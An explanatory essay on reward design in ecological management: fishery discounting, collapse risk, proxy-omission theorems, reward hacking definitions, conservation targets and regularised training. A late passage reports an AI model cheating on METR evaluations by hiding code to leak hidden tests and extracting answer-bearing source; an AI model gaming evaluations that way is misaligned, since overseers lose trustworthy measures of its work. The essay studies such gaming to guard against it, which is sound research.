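*Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) cites earlier work by Lande and colleagues, who found that when conditions vary randomly between good and bad years, immediate harvesting to extinction is often the economic optimum, even at discount rates that would be safe according to the formula without randomness. The 2018 paper avoids this problem by maximising the average yearly yield over an unlimited period, without discounting. The best policy then never depletes the stock, because a single large catch adds nothing to an average over endless years.

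The same property makes a long-run average insensitive to anything temporary, so closing a fishery for fifty years doesn't lower it either. The average also fails if the simulator gives the stock some unavoidable chance of dying out every year, because every policy then ends in extinction and averages zero. Some models include such a chance. *Mathematical model for sustainable fisheries resource management accounting for size spectrum* (2026), a study of the Japanese river fish ayu, assumes a natural extinction rate of 0.0001 a day and a further risk that grows with fishing and dominates when fishing is heavy.

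### The last year of a run

A simulated run must end, and if a planner is scored over 30 years, biomass left for year 31 adds nothing to its score. The first section's example stock, with $K = 10$ and $r = 0.4$, can supply 1 unit a year from a biomass of 5. Without discounting, a policy that takes 1 unit every year scores 30 over the 30 years. A policy that takes 1 unit a year for 29 years and then catches all 5 scores 34.

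If the fleet can catch at most 1.5 units a year, emptying the sea takes about seven years, so the policy would start doing so around year 24. A policy that takes only the stock as input, and not the date, can't save the emptying for the end of the run. But a short run can still push it towards overfishing throughout, as in the first section's ten-year comparison, where the short-sighted harvester won.

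Objectives of this kind appear in published work. *Optimal Control of Fluid Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) includes a fishery with several populations and maximises profit up to a final time $T$:

$$\int_0^T \sum_i \big(p_i q_i x_i(t) - C_i\big)\, u_i(t)\, dt$$

Here $u_i$ is the fishing effort on population $i$, $p_i$ the price of fish, $q_i$ how easily the fleet catches them and $C_i$ the cost of effort. No term values the fish left at time $T$, so near the end fishing is profitable whenever $x_i$ is above $C_i/(p_i q_i)$. With parameters at the middle of the paper's ranges, this threshold is about 0.67 units, or 19 per cent of a typical carrying capacity of 3.5. The paper uses the fishery to test a computing method, so the omission does little harm there, but a designer who used the same objective to set real quotas would create an incentive to fish each population down towards its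 threshold near the end.

One remedy is to reward the stock left at the end of the final year, but the size of that reward is hard to choose. If a fish left in the sea earns less than a caught fish, the policy still empties the sea in the last year. If it earns more, the policy stops fishing early to leave a larger stock. A high reward for each fish up to a target stock, and none for fish beyond it, avoids both problems if someone can choose a sensible target.

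Software can also learn the value of the final state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes TD-MPC2, a control method that plans a few steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of all later rewards. This estimate may be poor for states that training rarely visited, such as a nearly empty sea. It also uses the same discount factor as the rest of the reward, so it would still place little value on a slow-growing stock.

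Longer runs weaken the incentive for a final sweep. Over 100 years, the sweep raises the total from 100 to 104 units, a gain of 4 per cent, compared with 13 per cent over 30 years. A designer can train on 100-year runs and use only the first 30 years of the plan. But longer runs take more computing time, and small errors in the simulated biology have longer to accumulate.

Random end dates prevent the policy from knowing which year is the last. If every year has a chance $q$ of ending the run, the chance of reaching year $t$ is $(1-q)^t$, so the expected total is:

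$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big] = \sum_t (1-q)^t\, \mathbb{E}[R_t]$$

This is the ordinary discounted return with $\gamma = 1 - q$. Runs that last 30 years on average have $q = 1/30$, which gives a discount rate of about 0.034. The policy no longer makes a final sweep, but under Clark's assumptions it will liquidate any stock that grows more slowly than 3.4 per cent a year.

### Averages and the risk of collapse

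A 10 per cent chance of collapse per decade may sound tolerable. Over five decades, if the risk stays the same, it adds up to:

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

An average return can hide this. Suppose a bold policy catches 10 tonnes a year and carries that risk. Any collapse comes at the end of a decade and ends the fishery permanently. A cautious policy catches 8 tonnes a year and never causes a collapse.

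| Measure over 50 years | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average total catch | 410 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| Chance of collapse | 41% | 0% |
| Average catch in the worst 10% of runs | 100 tonnes | 400 tonnes |

The bold policy has the higher average, although it destroys the fishery in two runs out of five. If the runs last 60 years, the cautious policy has the higher average, 480 to 469. The biology is the same in both comparisons, but the ranking changes because the losses from an earlier collapse accumulate for another decade.

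Subtracting a penalty for collapse only partly helps, because the discount factor shrinks the penalty too. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a 1,000-point penalty for a collapse in year 50 reduces the return by about 77 points, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ by about 5. It is easier to control the chance of collapse by setting an undiscounted limit on it, as described in the previous section.

Any cap below 41 per cent on the chance of collapse within 50 years rules out the bold policy. A yearly risk of about 0.1 per cent stays under a 5 per cent cap for 50 years, but adds up to almost 10 per cent over a century. The cap does not limit risk after the period ends, so the end-of-run problem returns in another form.

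Worst-case measures judge a policy by its losses in bad runs. A strict worst-case rule is of little use in a random simulator, because a long enough series of bad years can destroy a stock under any policy, including no fishing. The average over the worst 5 or 10 per cent of runs is more practical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tested this measure on an inventory problem in which a shop sometimes faces a surge in demand. A learned policy that concentrated on the worst outcomes averaged −55.3 in the worst 5 per cent of runs, compared with −57.5 for one that used the plain average. An exact solution for the plain average reached −51.5, so in this test solving the problem exactly improved the bad runs more than switching to a cautious objective did.

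A third approach makes the degree of caution adjustable. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, use the entropic risk measure, which for a cost $z$ is:

$$\text{ERM}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta z}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, this is the average cost. As $\beta$ rises, the worst outcomes dominate. Santos and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should explore three rooms but may be damaged beyond repair on the way into the third. The better policy attempts the third room at low $\beta$ but stays in the first two at high $\beta$.

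For the two fisheries, the cost is the catch with its sign reversed. With the catch measured in hundreds of tonnes, the bold policy is worth 4.04 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 3.99 at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 4 for the cautious policy. A small amount of caution is therefore enough to change which policy is preferred, but the right $\beta$ depends on the units. If somebody records the catch in tonnes and leaves $\beta$ at 0.05, the policy becomes a hundred times more sensitive to risk.

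### The shallow lake

The shallow-lake problem is a standard test case for irreversible damage. A town gains economically from activities that release phosphorus into a lake. Too much phosphorus turns the lake eutrophic, meaning that algae take over and the water becomes murky. Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017), in *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management*, used the problem to compare ways of planning pollution control. The usual model for the phosphorus level $X_t$ is:

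$$X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + \varepsilon_t + \frac{X_t^q}{1 + X_t^q} - b X_t$$

The town chooses its release $a_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random natural inflow. The fraction is the phosphorus that returns to the water from the lake bed, and $bX_t$ is the amount the lake loses each year.

This example uses $q = 2$ and $b = 0.42$ and ignores the natural inflow. If the level is 0.5 and the town stops polluting, the bed returns 0.20 and the lake loses 0.21, so the water slowly clears. At 0.6, the bed returns 0.265 and the lake loses 0.252, so phosphorus keeps rising even without any pollution, until it settles at about 1.84. The tipping point is 0.54, where the two flows balance. If $b$ were above 0.5, losses would exceed returns at every level and the lake would always recover, but the town may not know $b$ accurately.

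Pollution benefits the town immediately, while the damage may come decades later, so a discounted total of the town's income gives little reason to protect the lake. *Confronting tipping points* (Ward, Singh and colleagues, 2015) keeps the goals separate. The optimiser maximises economic benefit, minimises phosphorus and maximises the probability of avoiding the threshold, often called reliability. The town can then see how much income it must give up for each gain in reliability, without first putting a price on losing the lake.

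Reliability needs to be defined carefully. Suppose a lake tips in the last year of a 100-year run. That run counts as a failure if reliability is the share of runs that never cross the threshold, but it scores 0.99 if reliability is the share of years below the threshold.

Quinn and colleagues compared open-loop plans, which fix every year's release in advance, with closed-loop plans, which set each release from the current phosphorus level, as a reinforcement-learning policy does. The closed-loop plans gave better and more robust trade-offs and were much easier to compute.

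The example lake shows why such rules help. With a fixed release of 0.04 a year, phosphorus settles at about 0.14, but a shock that lifts it above 0.33 sends the lake towards the murky state. If a rule can cut the release to zero, the lake can still recover from any level below 0.54. Rules also save computation because an open-loop plan needs a separate number for every year, while a rule can use the same few parameters throughout.

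Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three methods of searching for a plan under uncertainty about the lake itself. Across three versions of the problem, methods that considered robustness more during the search found more robust solutions. All of this work uses a hypothetical town, so it supports the reasoning about thresholds and rules but doesn't show how well any of the rules would protect a real lake.

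### Experiments with harvests and tipping points

In the early fishing experiment by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, described in the first section, the learned policy erred on the safe side by leaving slightly more fish than the optimal rule. This was lucky, because the reward gave no credit for extra fish in the sea. *Pretty darn good control* (2023) points out that the optimal rule can also close the fishery for several years in a row, a practical drawback that a reward for total catch can't capture.

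Their second experiment concerns an ecosystem near a tipping point, for which no optimal policy is known. A single number, such as temperature, describes the environment. It starts at 0.19 and rises steadily unless the manager acts. At about 0.215 the ecosystem collapses, and it then recovers only once the number falls to 0.165. The yearly reward is a benefit proportional to the state of the ecosystem, minus a penalty that rises with the square of the manager's effort.

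Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the learned policy with a rule that exactly cancels each year's deterioration. In 100 simulated runs of 500 steps, that rule kept the ecosystem so close to the tipping point that random variation eventually pushed most runs over it. The learned policy spent heavily at the start to move the ecosystem further away. It usually restored the ecosystem in the few runs that collapsed anyway, but it stopped intervening in 3 of the 100.

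The early spending took about 200 steps to pay off, so the same policy would have scored worse than the simple rule in a 100-step test. A low discount factor would have had a similar effect. The simple rule was also a weak baseline because it never tried to build a safety margin. A fixed rule that first improved the environment and then held it steady might have closed much of the gap. The policy abandons a nearly dead ecosystem because, under this reward, rescue costs more than the benefits it restores. People who value the ecosystem for its own sake might disagree with that choice, and they would have to change the reward to get a different policy.

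The fishery test in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows how much profit is lost by ignoring the future. The fish stock starts at carrying capacity, each run lasts 500 steps, and the reward is the profit $2h - 0.1h^2$ from a harvest of $h$. The survey measures how far each method falls short of a near-exact solution, averaged over 20 runs. The percentages below assume that the near-exact solution earned about 935, a figure inferred from the fixed harvest's results.

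| Method | Shortfall | Share of the best total lost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates growth, knows prices and costs | 14 | 1% |
| Estimates growth, prices and costs | 15 | 2% |
| Trial-and-error learning (Q-learning) | 275 | 29% |
| Fixed harvest of 0.5 | 447 | 48% |
| Evolved fixed harvest | 706 | 76% |
| Maximises this year's profit | 753 | 81% |

The short-sighted method harvested the permitted maximum of 1.5 units a step and emptied the sea within about 15 steps. Some of the evolved harvests also caused collapses. The two best methods had a large advantage because they started with the form of the growth equation and had to estimate only its parameters.

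The simulator probably understates the short-sighted method's loss. After the collapse, the method still earned about a sixth of the best yearly profit, because the simulator adds random variation to the stock even when no fish are left, so a good year creates fish from nothing. The loss would be larger if extinction were permanent in the simulator, and a policy trained without that change would learn that collapse is temporary.

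In *Sustainability of wildlife harvest in stochastic social-ecological systems*, Law, Linnell and colleagues compared four simpler rules for hunting moose, roe deer and willow ptarmigan, a game bird. The rules were a constant harvest, a fixed proportion of the population, a fixed proportion above a threshold with no hunting below it, and no hunting at all. Each simulation lasted 20 years and included errors in counting animals, setting quotas and carrying out the hunt. They scored the results with six combinations of ten measures, including harvest size and population stability, and didn't discount later years.

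Most of the 289,848 simulated cases are different settings of the same rules. After Law and colleagues chose the best settings for each rule, 108 comparisons remained. The threshold rule was best in 55.6 per cent of them and a constant harvest in 12 per cent. Always choosing the threshold rule lost an average of 1.19 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 12.2 per cent for a constant harvest. With badly chosen settings, the threshold rule could still do worse than a well-tuned simpler rule.

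Knowing the species, its starting numbers and how much conditions varied raised the share of correct choices from 55.6 to 63.9 per cent. Knowing which combination of measures would be used to judge the result raised it to 74.1 per cent. In these simulations, the choice of objective affected the best type of rule more than the biology did. The 20-year limit is part of the objective. Law and colleagues note that slow-breeding species such as moose could take a long time to recover from low numbers, but any recovery or further decline after year 20 does not affect the scores.

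## How optimisers exploit ecological measures

The reward in the previous section itself favoured overfishing, so the optimiser did not have to exploit a loophole. A reward can also cause damage by leaving out a goal, even if it measures the goals it includes accurately and over a sensible period.

Suppose a district has 90 square kilometres to divide among forest, grassland and wetland, with areas $x$, $y$ and $z$. People value all three, with diminishing returns, so the true value is:

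$$V = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y} + \sqrt{z}$$

Nobody surveys the wetland, so the proxy is only $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. The district starts with 70 square kilometres of wetland, and an optimiser gradually converts it.

| Forest, grassland, wetland (km²) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 70 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| 40, 40, 10 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 44, 44, 2 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| 45, 45, 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

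The proxy increases from each row of the table to the next. The true value also rises at first, because wetland is plentiful and forest is scarce. Turning the first square kilometre of wetland into forest adds about 0.15 for the extra forest and subtracts 0.06 for the lost wetland. By the third row, the same change adds about 0.08 and subtracts 0.16, but the proxy counts only the gain.

The district would look better than it did at the start until only about 2 square kilometres of wetland remained. Losing those last 2 square kilometres accounts for about 40 per cent of the fall from the peak. A weaker optimiser that stopped halfway would have left people better off.

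Counting more goals reduces the damage but does not remove it. An optimiser given a proxy for forest alone would turn the whole district into forest, with a true value of 9.5. Leaving out grassland instead of wetland would give the same true value of 13.4, because the three habitats have the same formula.

### When leaving something out must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising an incomplete proxy must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of them. The resource limit $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states $s$ are possible, and increasing any attribute uses resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

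Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If any wetland were left, the optimiser could convert it into something the proxy measures. This isn't always bad. If people valued the district at $2x + 2y + z$, the same conversion would raise the true value from 110 to 180.

The second theorem says when the loss can be as large as you like. Let $U$ be the true value. The condition is that for every level $u$, this set is compact, meaning closed and bounded:

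$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

The condition is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to any level $u$, however low, or below it, whichever algorithm is used. When the condition fails, an optimiser can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit without this happening.

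Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler set of conditions that is enough to guarantee compactness:

- The values of the attributes add up separately, and so do their costs.
- The cost of one more unit of an attribute never shrinks towards zero.
- The value of one more unit, relative to its cost, never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually approaches zero.

The district follows this pattern, but its wetland can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 13.4. If people valued wetland by its logarithm instead of its square root, the loss would have no limit, because $\ln z$ falls without bound as $z$ approaches zero. Real populations and habitats also stop at zero, so how bad the end state is depends on how bad people consider a complete loss, and they may consider the loss of a species very bad.

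The assumption that every attribute uses up resources matters just as much in ecology. Suppose a reward counts only the carbon in a forest whose trees also keep a stream cool. Warming the stream would free no resources for storing more carbon, so it wouldn't raise the reward. Leaving a goal out of the reward is dangerous when that goal competes with the counted ones for land, water or money. A designer who can't measure everything could start by looking for such goals.

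### Whether any proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a broader question, which is whether a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be safe to optimise. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

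Here $J$ is the expected return. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper's introductory example is a robot that cleans three rooms, but the same arithmetic applies to a planner restoring three wetlands. Suppose each wetland is worth 1 point. A proxy that counts the first two and ignores the third is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it is worth less. A proxy that counts only the first wetland is hackable, because it scores restoring that wetland above restoring the other two, which is worth twice as much.

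Ignoring differences in value can cause the same problem. If the wetlands are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is still unhackable. But if the third is worth 3, restoring the first two scores higher on the proxy than restoring the third alone, even though the first two are worth only 2.5 together.

There are only eight possible plans here, since the planner either restores each wetland or doesn't. The safe cases disappear once a policy can choose among them at random. For example, a policy that restores the second and third wetlands with 90 per cent probability, and otherwise does nothing, averages 1.8 in true value but only 0.9 on the proxy that counted the first two wetlands. Restoring only the first wetland scores 1 on both, so it ranks higher on the proxy despite its lower true value.

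Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally when policies may choose actions with any probabilities. In any environment with a finite number of states and actions, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. The proof requires only a region where the probabilities can shift slightly in every direction, and each of those sets contains one.

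For a finite list of policies the result is reversed. As long as at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't copy the true ranking. The American duck programme, for example, picks from a short list of regulations for each combination of duck numbers and habitat. If there are finitely many combinations, there are also finitely many deterministic policies. The theorem then guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but gives no reason to think that the mallard harvest is one.

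Many learned policies fall between these two cases. A neural network with far fewer adjustable numbers than the simulator has situations can produce infinitely many policies, but these are only a small fraction of all possible policies. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and another that doesn't, but no general rule. Their proofs also don't cover continuous states, such as the biomass of a fish stock. So a fishery manager can't use the theory to determine whether a particular network can game a particular quota reward.

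A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, because the definition counts any two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, including policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found gaming in five. They also cite cases in which the true reward rose with the proxy for much of training and then suddenly collapsed, so a good result early in training is weak evidence of safety.

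### Paying for the means

Designers often reward intermediate steps, such as trapping animals or fencing hectares, to help the policy learn, but these extra rewards can also lead it away from the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple environment in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes the best-scoring policy stay there forever. Reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can earn anything more, so its average reward is higher if it never reaches the goal.

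A hypothetical island with rats has the same structure. Eradicating the rats earns 100 points, but new ones arrive by ship once every 50 years, so repeated eradication averages 2 points a year. Trapping some of the rats each year without eradicating them earns 5 points a year. A policy that maximises the average reward therefore keeps the rats.

A high discount factor, which helped to protect slow-growing fish stocks, makes this problem worse. At $\gamma = 0.9$, permanent trapping is worth 50 points and repeated eradication about 100, so the policy eradicates the rats. At $\gamma = 0.99$, trapping is worth 500 and eradication about 253, so the policy farms the rats, because later years of trapping count for more.

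### CAPTAIN rewarded for area and for timber

The clearest ecological demonstration comes from the 2022 study in which Silvestro and colleagues introduced the CAPTAIN software. They trained it on simulated landscapes where human disturbance increased and the climate changed. At each step, the policy could spend part of a fixed budget on protecting a block of 25 cells, which immediately reduced the disturbance there and prevented it from rising again. The researchers trained policies with different rewards and compared each with a policy that chose blocks at random, averaging the results over 250 simulations.

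When rewarded for preventing extinctions, the policy protected 26 per cent more species than random choice and outperformed it in 97.2 per cent of the simulations. When rewarded for the amount of land protected, the policy bought the cheapest cells. It protected 27.6 per cent more cells than random choice but lost 13.6 per cent more species.

As in the restoration planner, the cheapest cells are also the least disturbed. That probably explains much of the result, because protecting them does little for species that are dying out in more disturbed cells. Better wildlife surveys wouldn't have fixed this, since using them wouldn't increase a reward based on area.

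The 13.6 per cent figure needs some caution. Silvestro and colleagues call the area policy considerably worse than random for species, but they also report that results varied widely between simulations and that the policy's species losses were not significantly different from random. The safer conclusion is that protecting over a quarter more land brought no detectable benefit to species.

Another version of the reward valued species by commercial worth, such as the price of their timber. The policy preserved total value well, but reduced species losses by only 10.9 per cent compared with random choice, and this difference wasn't significant either. It lost many species to protect a few expensive ones. If one tree species is worth 91 points and nine others are worth 1 point each, saving the first and losing the rest keeps 91 per cent of the value but only 10 per cent of the species.

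These results didn't surprise the researchers, who chose the two rewards to measure the trade-offs. The experiment shows what happens when software pursues an ordinary policy target literally, not how a system finds a trick its designers missed. It also includes a random baseline, which real conservation programmes almost never have.

Results need checking against survival even when the policy was trained to prevent extinctions. In one simulation detailed in the study, the protected blocks contained 447 species at some point, but only 421 species survived in the whole landscape. At least 26 species therefore died out despite having been in a reserve, and a reward for the number of species represented in reserves would have counted them as successes. Silvestro and colleagues attribute these losses to climate change, which protection couldn't stop.

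### Targets pursued by governments and landowners

Governments have also pursued targets for protected area. Aichi Target 11, one of 20 biodiversity targets that 196 nations agreed for 2011 to 2020, called for protecting 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of sea. It also required protected areas to be ecologically representative, well connected, and equitably and effectively managed.

Barnes, Glew and colleagues argue in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* that in practice the two percentages became the whole target, because they were simple and cheap to measure. When they wrote, before the 2020 deadline, at least 40 per cent of nations had already protected 17 per cent of their land. But over the previous decade, the range of ecosystems inside the world's protected areas had improved no more than it would have if governments had placed the new areas at random.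 More than a quarter of ecological regions on land, and half of those at sea, still had less than 5 per cent of their area protected.

This case closely resembles the CAPTAIN experiment. Barnes and colleagues say that the target rewarded large reserves on land that few people wanted for anything else. Unlike the wetland example, the target's text did include quality, but governments could announce progress without measuring it.

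Expanding protected areas can weaken existing protection. If a country doubles its protected area without hiring more rangers, each ranger has twice as much ground to cover. Barnes and colleagues cite an estimate that only 30 per cent of marine protected areas had enough capacity for effective management. They also warn that public support for new reserves is limited, so a government that uses it to protect land nobody threatens may have less left for places in danger.

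Barnes and colleagues wrote a commentary, and no one can observe what governments would have protected without Target 11. They cite work from 2009 on the bias towards siting reserves in high and remote locations. That was before the target period began, so the target can't have created the bias, though it may have encouraged it. The target may also have led governments to create some useful reserves that they wouldn't have created otherwise.

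One recommendation is to learn from targets that measure results directly, such as the Red List Index, which tracks how groups of species move between categories of extinction risk. But Newton (2011) had already warned in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* that the index could fail for the same reason as other indicators once it became a target.

Newton warned that the index could influence which species receive help. Suppose one project would move ten species from Vulnerable to Near Threatened, while another would save a single species from imminent extinction but leave it Critically Endangered. Only the first project would raise the index. Pressure to show progress could also affect how assessors classify species, which would make the data less reliable. Newton presents both risks as possibilities and calls for safeguards against manipulation.

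A third way to exploit a measure, seen in carbon markets, is to choose places where the baseline is wrong. Suppose a scheme pays landowners for carbon above the regional average of 100 tonnes per hectare. The region contains moist forest that naturally holds 150 tonnes per hectare and dry forest that holds 50. Owners of moist forest can join and earn credits for 50 tonnes per hectare without changing anything, while owners of dry forest have no reason to join. The scheme then pays for carbon that was already there, even though the average is correct for the region as a whole.

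In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (2022), Badgley and colleagues argued that California's scheme had this fault. Its regional averages combined forests that naturally store different amounts of carbon, and projects tended to be on land that naturally stores more than the average. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the scheme, disputed the findings. The mechanism doesn't require dishonest landowners, because anyone who compares the payment with the cost of joining will be drawn to the same plots.

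### What carries over to algorithms

Of the patterns seen in human cases, the selection of cheap options carries over best to optimisers. A ministry looking for easy hectares and a program rewarded for area both favour whatever earns the most credit for the least money. If unthreatened land is cheap, both will tend to choose it, even if nobody intends to cheat. An algorithm that could choose where to place carbon projects would likewise favour plots with generous baselines, and it could compare every plot in the region. Designers can therefore use the human cases as a source of loopholes to try in a simulator.

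Officials' responses to conservation targets are a poor guide to how often a trained policy will game them. Officials know what a target is for and have other reasons for acting, whereas a trained policy has no such reasons of its own. A minister might protect an expensive valley because voters love it, or choose a remote plateau because a mining company lobbied for the valley, regardless of the target.

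Some of the ways people game these measures also require abilities that most ecological software lacks. CAPTAIN can only choose places, so it can't persuade an assessor to reclassify a species or negotiate an easier baseline. Newton's second risk would become relevant if a policy also controlled the surveys used to score it.

On the other hand, software can run thousands of simulated decades, far more than any ministry could experience. It may find errors in the simulator that have no equivalent in nature, such as a mistake in an equation that creates extra fish to harvest. But designers can find a simulated failure in days and repeat the run under a different reward, while it took years to see where governments were placing their reserves.

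### Language models given ecological tasks

A manager could also ask a language model to run a system without training it on a reward. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in this way. The tasks used the same ideas as the target-range tests described earlier, but reduced them to numbers in text. At each step, the model received the current figures and the reward for its last action, then replied with its next action. Each model did ten trials of 100 steps on each task.

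The four tasks were:

- harvesting a resource that regrows
- keeping one quantity near a target while it changed at random
- keeping two independent quantities near their targets
- dividing a limited harvest between two goals with diminishing returns

Both models largely succeeded with one target. With two, they often started well and then pushed one quantity far past its target, even as the reward fell. By step 28 of one GPT-4o mini trial, the second quantity was 287 above its target. From step 31 the model added 15, 20 and then 25 units to it, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the second quantity was almost 11,000 above its target, while the first was only 6 below its own.

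The harvest-sharing task produced a similar pattern. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the harvest fairly evenly at first, but by step 11 it was giving all 10 available units to the first goal. It continued this way to the end and finished with totals of 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second. Telling the models that they needed to balance the goals helped considerably, although GPT-4o mini still finished one such trial with 125 and 1,105.

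In the resource task, the resource survived under both models. One harvested too much and slowed the regrowth, while the other let the resource build up to its maximum and then took less than it could have.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the failures as frequent and systematic, but they give selected examples instead of total scores, so their paper doesn't provide a failure rate. They also say that in the two-target task the models neglected one quantity while maximising the other. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say that this happened only sometimes.

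These failures aren't specification gaming, because the reward correctly penalised excess and the models that overshot scored badly on the stated objective as well. The experiment is better evidence that a language model may not keep following a target range, even a well-written one.

The cause is unknown. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, or that their training may have taught them to maximise by default, but the experiments don't show which explanation is right. A full context window is an unlikely cause, since the models were far from their limits. Both models are old and small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones might do better. The results are also weak evidence about how policies trained by reinforcement learning on an ecological simulator would behave.

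Gaming in the strict sense persists in much stronger models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow.

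The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
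|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and the same runs. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

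OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. The tasks weren't ecological, but they show that a highly capable model can exploit the gap between a score and the work it is meant to measure, even when testers are looking for this. Someone comparing fishery policies would have a similar problem if some of the highest-scoring simulated runs relied on an error in the fish population model.

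No ecological study described here reports a deployed controller gaming its reward. That isn't much reassurance, because almost all of these policies have stayed in simulators, so there has been little opportunity to catch one. Gaming would also be easy to miss. If a policy raised the surveyed biomass of a fish stock while the seabed deteriorated, the manager's main figure would improve every year, and only someone separately checking the seabed would notice the damage.

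## Training methods that limit unforeseen exploitation

A designer who expects a fishing policy to damage the seabed can add a reward term or a limit for the seabed. Several training methods offer some protection against harms that nobody foresaw by restricting how far an optimiser can push a proxy, whatever the proxy leaves out. Each requires the user to supply something in place of the missing measurement, such as a record of tolerable past decisions or a range of acceptable results.

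### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines specification gaming relative to a reference policy, a rule that people already use or trust. The proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy normally visits. Gaming occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

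One of their examples is a simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journey times when people drive normally. The trained cars block the slip roads, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely but stops the cars behind them from ever joining it. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in normal traffic did not show that it could happen.

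The remedy is to penalise a policy for visiting states and actions that are rare under the reference policy. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. The chi-squared divergence measures how far this differs from the reference policy's share, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

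Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Suppose past managers ignored the state of the stock and set a moderate quota in 90 per cent of years, a high one in 9 per cent and an extreme one in 1 per cent. A policy that always sets the extreme quota has $\chi^2 = 99$. If $r$ is 0.6, its proxy score must exceed the managers' average by about 8 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. A policy that divides the years equally between moderate and high quotas needs a gain of about 1.1 standard deviations.

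The training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), has four steps:

1. Run the reference policy in the simulator and record the states and actions it visits.
2. Do the same with the policy in training.
3. Train a second network to tell the two records apart, which gives an estimate of how much more often the new policy visits each state and action.
4. Subtract a penalty based on that estimate from the proxy reward, update the policy, and repeat from step 2.

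Language model training usually compares two policies only by the actions they would choose in the same situation, which can miss slow changes. In the first section's fishery, a quota of 1 unit a year holds the stock steady at 5. Raising the quota to 1.05 changes each year's action only slightly, but it wipes out the stock in 32 years. The states are then completely different from those under the old quota, and a penalty based on visited states would reflect that difference.

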